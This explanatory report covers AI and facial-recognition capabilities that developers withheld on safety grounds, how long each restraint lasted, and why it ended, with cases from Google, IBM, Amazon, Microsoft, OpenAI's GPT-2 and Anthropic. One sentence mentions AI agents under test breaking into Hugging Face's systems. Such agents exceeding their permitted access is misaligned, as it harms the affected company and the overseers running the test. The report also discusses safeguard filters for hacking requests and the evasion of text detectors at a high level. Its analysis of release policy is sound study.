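# Capabilities AI developers withheld on safety grounds, and how long the restraint lasted

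## What it means to withhold a capability, and how to time it

A withheld capability is something an AI system can do that its developer keeps from some or all users, giving safety as the reason. It might be the ability to write convincing false news or break into other people's computers. The practice runs from facial recognition in 2011 to 30 November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. How long does such restraint last, and why does it end?

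### Four forms of restraint

The strictest form of withholding is not to release the system at all, as when Google announced its image generator Imagen but let nobody outside the company use it. In a staged release, the developer publishes successively larger or less limited versions and studies misuse between the steps, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Under vetted access, only organisations or people the developer has approved may use the system. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The mildest form is a ban on certain uses of an otherwise open product, such as the rule against military use in OpenAI's usage policy until January 2024.

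*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release. Only the developer can use a fully closed system. The next levels are gradual or staged release, hosted access, where people use the system through a simple interface on the developer's servers, and access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the system. The last two are downloadable models and fully open ones, whose training data and code are also public. Each step towards openness makes the system easier for outsiders to audit and study and harder for the developer to control. Separately, a developer can screen users at several of these levels, but screening works badly for downloadable models because an approved recipient can pass the files on.

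The most important step on this scale for measuring duration is the release of open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Until then, the developer can still widen or restrict access. Weights can also leak before the developer publishes them. In 2022, Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later.

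Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) is the standard account of how to offer a capability while keeping control of it. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a system without giving them a copy. This needs two kinds of control working together. Use controls limit what people may do with the system; OpenAI barred customers of its language model GPT-3 from producing spam. Modification controls stop people from undoing those limits by altering or reverse-engineering the model. Running the model in the cloud gives the developer both kinds of control and lets it cut a customer off later. Shevlane classes the release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure instead, since OpenAI chose which versions to publish but could not control a version after publishing it.

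An old objection to withholding capabilities is that it concentrates power in the developer, and Solaiman treats this as one of the most prominent arguments for wider access. That power also affects how long restraint lasts, because a developer that controls access can usually lift the limits it sets. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that staged release and structured access are decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead.

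### Starting and stopping the clock

Comparing cases requires a start date and an end date, and neither is obvious. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). The public heard of it on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement. Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April. This report times every case from the public announcement of the limit, which here is 7 April. That leaves out six weeks of internal use, but developers seldom say when a capability first worked, and anyone can check the date of an announcement.

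At the other end there are two dates to record. One is the first relaxation, a dated change that lets more people use the withheld capability, or use it for more purposes. The other is general availability, when any customer can use the product without individual approval. They can lie far apart: OpenAI published a larger GPT-2 after about three months, while the largest came 264 days after the announcement, by the count in Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

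Commey would have release records give four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights became available, and when a given kind of user could actually use it. The last date is a reasonable one to want. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, so most people could download it but not use it. However, hardly anyone publishes such dates, and general availability is the closest substitute that allows a consistent comparison.

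A restraint still in force on 6 December 2026 counts as ongoing, and its length is measured up to that day. Anthropic's pause on general release, announced on 30 November, is therefore counted as six days long. This figure is a minimum, so averaging it with the lengths of finished cases would make recent restraints look short merely because they are recent.

Some cases have two correct durations, one for the model and one for the capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two configurations of a single set of trained weights, both released on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, in which automated filters spot requests related to hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model. Only vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacked those filters. Anthropic had kept this class of model from the public for 63 days, and on 9 June it was still withholding the hacking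 ability from the public. Both figures belong in the record, because the release date marks when the public got the product, not the hacking ability that Anthropic had named as the danger.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders cannot time a restraint that a developer never announced. At the closed end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group inside the developer knows that a system exists. Outsiders sometimes learn of one by accident, as with the leaked Mythos draft, or after something goes wrong. OpenAI, for example, named an internal-only research model, IM1, in its August 2026 account of how AI agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model kept for internal research was not necessarily withheld for safety, which makes restraint harder to identify. Formal disclosure provides only some of the missing information. *The 2025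 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what AI companies make public, counted seven developers that disclose the stages of a model's release, seven that disclose the level of risk they would find unacceptable, and nine that published a roadmap of coming products.

It is hard to say which way this skews the durations, because the missing cases include both capabilities that companies quietly shelved for good, which would be among the longest cases, and delays of a few weeks that seemed too minor to announce.

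The word "safety" causes a different problem because it can also cover high running costs, an unfinished product, fear of lawsuits or a wish for attention, and several of these may apply at once. In the leaked draft, Anthropic warned of serious cybersecurity risks, but it also described the model as not yet ready for general release and, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, as very expensive to serve. Sceptics soon asked whether the company simply lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported both that suspicion and Anthropic's reply that its motive was purely safety. OpenAI repeated the capacity theory in a note to investors, according to a report carried by The Edge Singapore, but OpenAI is a rival and was promoting its own larger computing supply. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom OpenAI had cited, later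 sympathised in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* with people who regard such warnings as marketing. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ thought the restriction might well be good publicity but still saw plenty of substance behind it.

Developers probably usually have mixed motives for withholding a capability. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue and its hold over users and their data, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Shevlane accepts that commercial considerations partly explain OpenAI's limits on GPT-3. Fable 5 also has filters meant to stop people from training a competing model on its answers or using it to build advanced AI. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. The filters also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell from their design which purpose mattered more.

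A sacrifice by the developer is some evidence that safety was the real reason for withholding a capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Staff reassignments are easier to count. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. An announcement of restraint proves little by itself, because it can please investors. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced a delay in training its next model.

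The timing and shape of a limit are more informative about a developer's reasons. The stated reason is more credible if the developer says in advance what has to change before release, and the release then follows that change rather than a rival's launch or a new data centre. It is also more credible if the limit outlasts the other explanations for it. Once Anthropic could serve Fable 5 to everybody, a shortage of computing power no longer explained why the hacking ability stayed blocked, although it may still explain part of the wait before June. The same test can also count against a developer. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell its shares to the public. The two events were only close in time, but either a finished safeguard or an approaching share sale would lead us to expect a release in June.

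A limit may also lapse without notice. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the explicit ban on military and warfare uses from its policy and kept a narrower rule against harming people, including by developing weapons. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (The Intercept, 2024) reported the change within the week, and Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, wrote that it had mostly gone unnoticed until then. The recorded end date of such a ban may therefore be when a journalist noticed the change rather than when the company made it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe a system that partly addresses this problem. It repeatedly tests models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and records what the models refuse to discuss, and it has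 detected policy changes that the companies never announced. But it cannot date a lapse that came before the testing began.

### Two explanations for how long restraint lasts

One explanation is that competition erodes restraint. When a rival's product or an open model offers roughly the same capability, it draws customers away from the developer withholding it. It also weakens the case for withholding the capability, because people can get it elsewhere. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that motivated people could replicate GPT-2's results even if OpenAI didn't release it.

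In Commey's model, a group of would-be users finds substitutes for a withheld capability at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that the group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth *q* to the group, releasing it at that point adds an expected *q* · e^(−λt) to what the group would have had anyway. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, which leaves about 39% of the effect of withholding after one year and 15% after two. For defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain shared software, the rate is 0.70, which leaves about half the effect after one year. On those numbers, the restriction delays defenders longer than the attackers it is aimed at. Casual wrongdoers have few routes to a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and withholding keeps nearly all its effect on them.

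No one has measured these rates, but one finding about hacking skill gives a rough indication of the pace. According to Commey, the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Competition may push developers to relax their limits. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the group's tracking of company policies, reports that failures to keep commitments occur where a commitment conflicts with shipping a model. Amodei agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that recruits and customers also reward visible responsibility, so rivals copy it. Amodei has an obvious interest in that view. Commey's point that controlled access can be profitable is another reason to expect some limits to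 survive competition.

The other explanation is that restraint lasts when people can point to a victim, a scandal or a convincing demonstration of the danger, and fades when the harm stays hypothetical. OpenAI's researchers also gave this some support. They wrote in 2019 that examples of real-world misuse would affect the timing of their releases, and they listed the minimal evidence of misuse among their reasons for publishing the largest GPT-2.

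The record could contradict either explanation. If competition ends restraint, relaxations should cluster soon after substitutes appear, and a limit that lasts for years while rivals sell the same capability is evidence against this explanation. If visible danger preserves restraint, developers should not lift limits while well-documented harm is occurring. A developer may also relax a limit because it has built a safeguard that works, which can happen whether or not either explanation is true. Both causes can also be present at once, since a rival's release of the withheld capability provides a substitute, and people's misuse of it makes the danger visible.

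## Facial recognition kept from police and developers, 2011–2026

Between 2011 and 2020, Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced they were holding back some form of facial recognition. Police could buy the technology from other companies the whole time, so these cases are an early test of whether competition ends restraint. Most of the limits seem to have lasted, though several were narrower than the headlines about them.

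### From a face to a name

Face identification means finding out who an unknown person is from their face. The software compares that face with every face in a gallery, which might hold a police force's mug shots, a country's passport photographs or a short watchlist of wanted people. Unlocking a phone is an easier task, because the phone only has to compare the face with its owner's.

The software first finds the face in the image, and usually straightens and crops it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called the face vector. Its developers have trained it on many photographs so that two pictures of the same person produce vectors that are closer together than those of different people. The system compares the new vector with each one in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. Finally, it returns everyone who scores above a threshold chosen by the operator.

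A facial recognition match is an estimate of likeness. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing division, tells customers that face comparison in its Rekognition service predicts how likely two images are to show the same person and "does not provide definitive identifications". Some systems return a ranked list of candidates, which can have a name at the top even when the right person is not in the database searched. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports that the FBI's face search returns such a list and that bureau policy treats the candidates as leads, not as probable cause.

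Even a small error rate produces many false matches when the gallery is large. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *p*, a search of a gallery of *N* people produces *pN* false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With an error rate of one in 100,000 and a gallery of a million mug shots, each search turns up about ten innocent people on average, and only about one search in 22,000 turns up none. If the operator raises the match threshold until the error rate falls to one in ten million, roughly one search in ten will still turn up an innocent person, and the software will miss more of the people it should find.

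Live facial recognition, in which police cameras scan passers-by, requires far more comparisons because every passer-by is a new search. Scanning 500,000 faces against a watchlist of 1,000 people would take 500 million comparisons. At one error per 100,000 comparisons, that would produce 5,000 false alerts. Real systems can do much better. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. The trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests, so its low error rate did not make it useful.

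The formula also assumes that all strangers are equally dissimilar, but some people look more alike than others. In central London, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after live facial recognition matched him to his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Thompson challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology, but the High Court upheld it on 21 April 2026, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

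### Google's refusals of 2011 and 2018

On 31 May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference that Google had built facial recognition and withheld it over privacy concerns. He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported these remarks in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* and was skeptical of them.

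Schmidt told an audience at the University of Minnesota about a system that could photograph a room and try to name everyone in it, the Star Tribune reported. It had a 50% chance of naming a person who faced the camera if at least 13 pictures of that person were online.

The start date is slightly uncertain. Google was already holding the technology back in 2010 pending more thorough testing, according to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*. But Google was only postponing release then, and Schmidt effectively refused it in May 2011, so the later date is better. Google gave the system to no outside customer, named no exceptions, and does not appear to have released it in the fifteen and a half years since. In May 2011 Schmidt also called a database of faces "unlikely" for Google but predicted that some other company would "cross that line", according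 to Newser's *Google* (2011).

Google next withheld facial recognition from software developers. On 13 December 2018, in a post mostly about health and charity projects in Asia, Google executive Kent Walker wrote that the company's cloud division was holding off on offering "general-purpose facial recognition APIs" until it had settled major questions about the technology and the rules for its use. Such an API would have let any customer build face identification into its own product. IAPP's *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech* noted that Walker did not name the questions. He also did not make clear whether police and armed forces could still buy the technology.

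This was a looser promise than Schmidt's. The phrase "general-purpose" leaves room for narrower products, and because Google never listed the questions it would answer, nobody outside the company can tell when it has done so. But the promise also has no deadline that would force Google to reconsider. Google seems not to have announced an end to it, and if the policy still stands, it was a week short of eight years old on 6 December 2026.

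### What tests had found by 2020

By then researchers had evidence that commercial face software worked worse on some groups of people. The best-known study, Gender Shades, published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft, tested whether software could tell a person's gender from a photograph. According to Consumer Reports, IBM's software had an error rate of almost 35% on darker-skinned women and under 1% on lighter-skinned men. This was strong evidence that IBM's software did not work equally well for everyone, but the study did not test whether software could identify individuals, so the 35% figure is not an error rate for police searches.

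In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested identification itself by running photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mug shots. Vanian (2020) reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* that Amazon disputed the test. The dispute was largely about the confidence threshold. The ACLU had used the default of 80%, and Amazon recommended a much higher one for police. Amazon's objection was a fair point about accuracy, but it also showed how much the results depended on a setting that each customer could choose.

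The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests face-matching software, produced broader evidence. In November 2018 it reported that the share of searches in which the software failed to find the right photograph had fallen from 4% to 0.2% in four years. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms. In comparisons of one photograph with another, many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In gallery searches, false matches were more common for African American women, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences between groups.

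NIST found the same general pattern as Gender Shades, and Consumer Reports described its work as confirming that paper, but NIST measured a different error that matters more for police work. In the earlier example with a million mug shots and the stricter threshold, a tenfold higher error rate would raise the chance of at least one false match from about 10% to 63%.

### IBM's letter and its British contracts

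After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress about police reform. IBM (2020) stated that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. It had also stopped developing the technology, according to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development*. IBM's announced withdrawal went further than those of Amazon and Microsoft later that week because it applied to all customers, not only police.

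Two months later IBM signed a £7 million contract with Britain's Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing and immigration. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM was to supply a platform that let police search several databases and look for matches using the national police database's own biometric algorithm. IBM was arguably selling access to face matching without selling its own facial recognition.

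A larger contract in 2023 made that distinction harder to maintain. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, a joint investigation with The Verge, revealed that the contract was worth £54.7 million and covered a national biometrics platform that would offer facial recognition to immigration and law enforcement officials. The contract runs from 28 June 2023 to 27 June 2028, according to the Home Office's notice (2023). By the time it began, Krishna's letter was no longer on IBM's website; TechSpot used archived copies to date its removal to early 2022.

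Campaigners at Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK called IBM's Home Office contract a reversal. According to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear*, they argued that IBM had promised to stop comparing one face with a whole database. IBM maintained that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment. It has an argument, since a platform built for one ministry is not a general-purpose product, and checking a visa applicant's photograph is some way from mass surveillance. IBM also may not be supplying the matching algorithm, as UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher* describes a system that integrates separate "matching engine software".

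The five-year contract is more consistent with the exact wording of the letter than with typical press coverage, such as Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Because the contract let police and immigration officials use face matching through an IBM system, 28 June 2023 is a reasonable date for the first relaxation, just over three years after the letter. If the £7 million contract counts, the first relaxation came two months after the letter.

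### Amazon's moratorium and the FBI

Amazon had more to lose than IBM, because it was selling Rekognition to police. The ACLU (2020) had exposed those sales in 2018 and had led a campaign against them since. On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a pause in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, saying it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules. It exempted organisations that used Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families.

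Congress passed no such law. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely on 18 May 2021 (ACLU of Washington, 2021), three weeks before it was due to expire. A spokesperson declined to give further details, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

The moratorium's scope is less clear than its dates. In the June 2020 post, Amazon wrote simply of "police use" of its facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms of service and found no mention of a moratorium on 24 June. The 26 June copy included one, but it covered only criminal investigations, which was narrower than what Amazon had announced publicly about two weeks earlier.

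The terms that AWS updated on 11 May 2026 still contain that limit. They bar "police departments" from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. But they also set conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses it in such investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the system. These conditions seem to mean that some law enforcement agencies are not "police departments" and can already use the feature, especially since AWS cites an FBI statement as a model for the public disclosure. However, AWS may just be keeping the conditions ready for when the moratorium ends.

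The gap became important in January 2024, when FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found Rekognition in the US Justice Department's inventory of AI systems. The FBI was customising the software, under the name Project Tyr, to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and video. The entry did not mention facial recognition. The bureau had bought the software through a third party and had not yet decided where its training data would come from, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon of 2 minds with law enforcement deals*.

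The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2024), a New York campaign group, accused Amazon of a "flagrant violation" of its own policy. Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the moratorium, which had only ever covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. It added, correctly, that Rekognition has many functions that do not involve faces. Customers need separate permissions to call the object and face functions, so the FBI could search for guns without using face comparison.

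But Computer Weekly had also asked whether the moratorium covers federal agencies, whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face functions, and whether local police could use them through the FBI. Amazon's published reply did not answer these questions, and the FBI declined to comment. The inventory entry is weak evidence of a breach, and Amazon's reply is equally weak evidence that it had blocked the FBI from face identification.

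In the Justice Department's inventory for 2025, the US Marshals Service listed a plan to use Rekognition to compare new prisoners' faces with those already in its records, to avoid creating duplicates. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported that the plan had not yet been deployed and that AWS did not comment on whether it would violate the moratorium. Avoiding duplicate prisoner records is probably not a criminal investigation as Amazon uses the term, but the plan would still give a law enforcement agency access to Amazon's face comparison.

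There are similar doubts about Britain. Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee who sued over his dismissal, alleged that Amazon had sold Rekognition to British police and that they had run it against millions of mug shots. Biometric Update had not verified the documents behind his claim when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, and Amazon denied breaching the moratorium. Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* cited separate Financial Times reporting that British police had kept and used Rekognition after June 2020. Amazon had never publicly promised to close existing police accounts, so some police customers may have kept their access.

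None of this establishes that Amazon relaxed its restraint on a particular date, so the restraint counts as ongoing, at almost six and a half years. The ban that has lasted covers only one feature, for one kind of customer and one purpose.

### Microsoft's wait for a national law

Microsoft followed Amazon a day later, on 11 June 2020, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on the technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition* carried a shorter version of this condition. Smith's promise covered only US police departments, so Microsoft could still sell the technology to foreign police and other customers.

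Four years later, in May 2024, Microsoft applied a similar rule to Azure OpenAI, the service through which its cloud customers use OpenAI's models, some of which can interpret photographs. The new terms barred US police departments from using the service for facial recognition. This extended the restraint to a capability that had barely existed in 2020. Police in other countries again faced fewer restrictions, but Microsoft barred police everywhere from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings.

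The 2024 terms are the latest firm evidence of Microsoft's position, but Smith's condition remains unmet. Members of Congress were still trying to pass a moratorium in September 2026. Their bill would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*) and tie some federal grants to matching state bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). A company that ties its restraint to a law has no obvious moment to abandon it while the law is stalled, and the same deadlock may have helped to keep Amazon's moratorium in place.

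### Police had other suppliers

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet and lets police search them for a face. Its product uses much the same idea that Schmidt said Google had shelved. In January 2020, five months before Amazon's moratorium, the New York Times brought Clearview to wide attention, and the company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. FedScoop reported that the US Marshals Service was still using Clearview in 2025. The Justice Department described the results as investigative leads that officers must corroborate.

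Clearview offers police more than Rekognition did, because a Rekognition customer has to supply its own gallery of faces. Police who only wanted to search mug shots had other suppliers too. Detroit's police had run a facial recognition system since 2017 and used it in 117 investigations in 2020, the year of the refusals. The FBI's inventory for 2025 included five new projects that use suggested face matches and other data to generate leads. Four of them were already in operation, and the bureau rarely names its vendors.

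The refusals took little away from police as a whole, and Amazon and Microsoft kept to them despite rivals' sales. This counts against the view that companies abandon a restraint once customers can get the same thing elsewhere. But it is not a severe test, because Amazon kept selling Rekognition to businesses and neither company depended on police departments for much of its income. Selling to police would also have brought back the protests of 2020 for a small market. Facebook, which used facial recognition to tag people in photographs, shut that system down in 2021 while other companies continued to identify people by their faces.

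Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false facial recognition match, and by 2021 the press had reported several such arrests in the United States, all of Black men. In April and June 2026 the ACLU filed two more wrongful-arrest suits over incorrect matches, in Maryland and Florida. These cases gave Amazon and Microsoft a reason to keep their limits, but police forces kept buying the technology and other companies kept selling it.

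## GPT-2's staged release, 2019

OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for 264 days in 2019, then published it for anyone to download. By comparison, Amazon and Microsoft have limited police use of their facial recognition for more than six years. Other groups had already built models similar to GPT-2 by the time OpenAI published it, but competition may not be the only reason for the release, because OpenAI had said months earlier that it expected to publish the full model.

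### What GPT-2 was and what OpenAI feared

GPT-2 is a language model, meaning it estimates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. A program can write whole pages by repeatedly running the model, picking one of the likely words and adding it to the text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which it found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest of the four versions had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model.

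OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. In the best-known sample, the model continued two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes as a fluent news story that included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. Even on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

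OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would make it much cheaper to write misleading news, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages, all of which people could already do by hand. It therefore published only the smallest version and withheld the three larger ones, along with the training data and code.

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with AI researchers to describe how OpenAI reached this decision. A senior employee remembered people saying that the model should not be released before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The same employee said that withholding it was partly symbolic, a chance to break with the field's habit of publishing everything. OpenAI's staff also expected others to release similar systems in the usual way, and wanted to draw attention to the risks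 first. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the possible uses of a related design.

### Four releases in nine months

| Largest version public | Date in 2019 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 14 February | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| 355 million | May | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
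| 774 million | 20 August | A model agreement for sharing with researchers and a first report on the release |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November | A stronger detector and the final report |

OpenAI at first said the two smallest models had 117 million and 345 million parameters, so some accounts use those figures. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened.

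The delays were meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models. From May, OpenAI also gave selected outside researchers access to the two largest versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Of the four institutions that took part, Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model, the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon worked on bias.

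### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. For each of the three larger versions, they generated 20 continuations and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions scored about 75%, which was statistically similar to the genuine articles. In its August post releasing the 774-million version, OpenAI reported that one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the New York Times. It wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

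Choosing the best articles by hand makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second survey in which a script threw out continuations with common faults, such as stray advertisements. Readers rated each article's clarity, accuracy and believability, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

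OpenAI wrote in November that the increase in score from 6.72 for the 774-million version to 6.91 for the full model seemed low and made it more inclined to publish the full model. The reasoning was that anyone could already download the 774-million version, so a propagandist would gain only the difference between the two. That comparison is right for a single decision but is a poor rule for a series of releases, because each one raises the baseline for the next. A developer could publish something far more persuasive than its first model without ever taking a large step. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, more than four times the 0.19-point increase that OpenAI cited.

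The average may also understate the full model's usefulness to a propagandist, who can discard weaker articles, because Solaiman and colleagues reported that the model's advantage lay mainly in its best ones. However, the two largest versions had done about equally well in the first survey, which used only hand-picked articles. The evidence that the full model was only a small step up from the next largest is therefore fairly good, but it covers only how credible readers found the text, and OpenAI had originally worried about the cost of producing it.

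The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected writing from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and fine-tuned, or further trained, a copy of the model on each collection. They had no good way to score ideology directly, so they compared the most distinctive words in each model's output and checked whether its topics grouped by ideology. The adapted models learned the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly and could write consistent propaganda. The tests showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group was attempting it.

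OpenAI did much of the detection work itself. Its simple detector, based on the frequency of words and word pairs, was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% of the time on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, built by fine-tuning another company's language model, was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest version.

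That accuracy was still too low for a website to rely on. The tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts, but people wrote most of the posts on real sites in 2019. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector was wrong about 5% of both the human and the GPT-2 posts. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 human posts, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector was also less accurate on passages shorter than about 70 words, as most social media posts are, and anyone who downloaded it could practise evading it.

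The Middlebury team found a more promising use for detectors in investigating networks of accounts. Grover, a detector from another research group, missed most of the text from the fine-tuned models but hardly ever mistook human writing for machine writing. If it flagged even 1 or 2% of a network's posts, investigators would have good reason to suspect that a language model was involved.

### Copies built during the wait

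In its February post, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, but argued that withholding the model would at least limit how many did so at first. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a family of models much like GPT-2 but specialised in news. The project took about two months. In the team's tests, people trusted Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by humans. The team followed OpenAI in not publishing its largest text generator, but it released the training code and emailed the generator to researchers who asked for it. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

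In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2. According to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the work took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free computing time, which he later valued at about $43,000. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

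OpenAI's policy chief, Jack Clark, called Leahy to explain the risks in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing his model. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, then persuaded him not to. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that laboratories ought to be able to delay a release without others undercutting them. Leahy's model also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. On one standard test of predicting the last word of a passage, where a lower score is better, it scored 109 and OpenAI's scored 8.6, according to Leahy's *Addendum*.

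On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, researchers at Brown University released the first open equivalent of the full GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost of training the model, which was the same size as the full GPT-2, at about $50,000 in cloud computing. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no experience of language modelling, and they argued that a great many others could therefore do the same. Their work was made easier by Grover's published code, which they adapted. On most tests their model did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million version.

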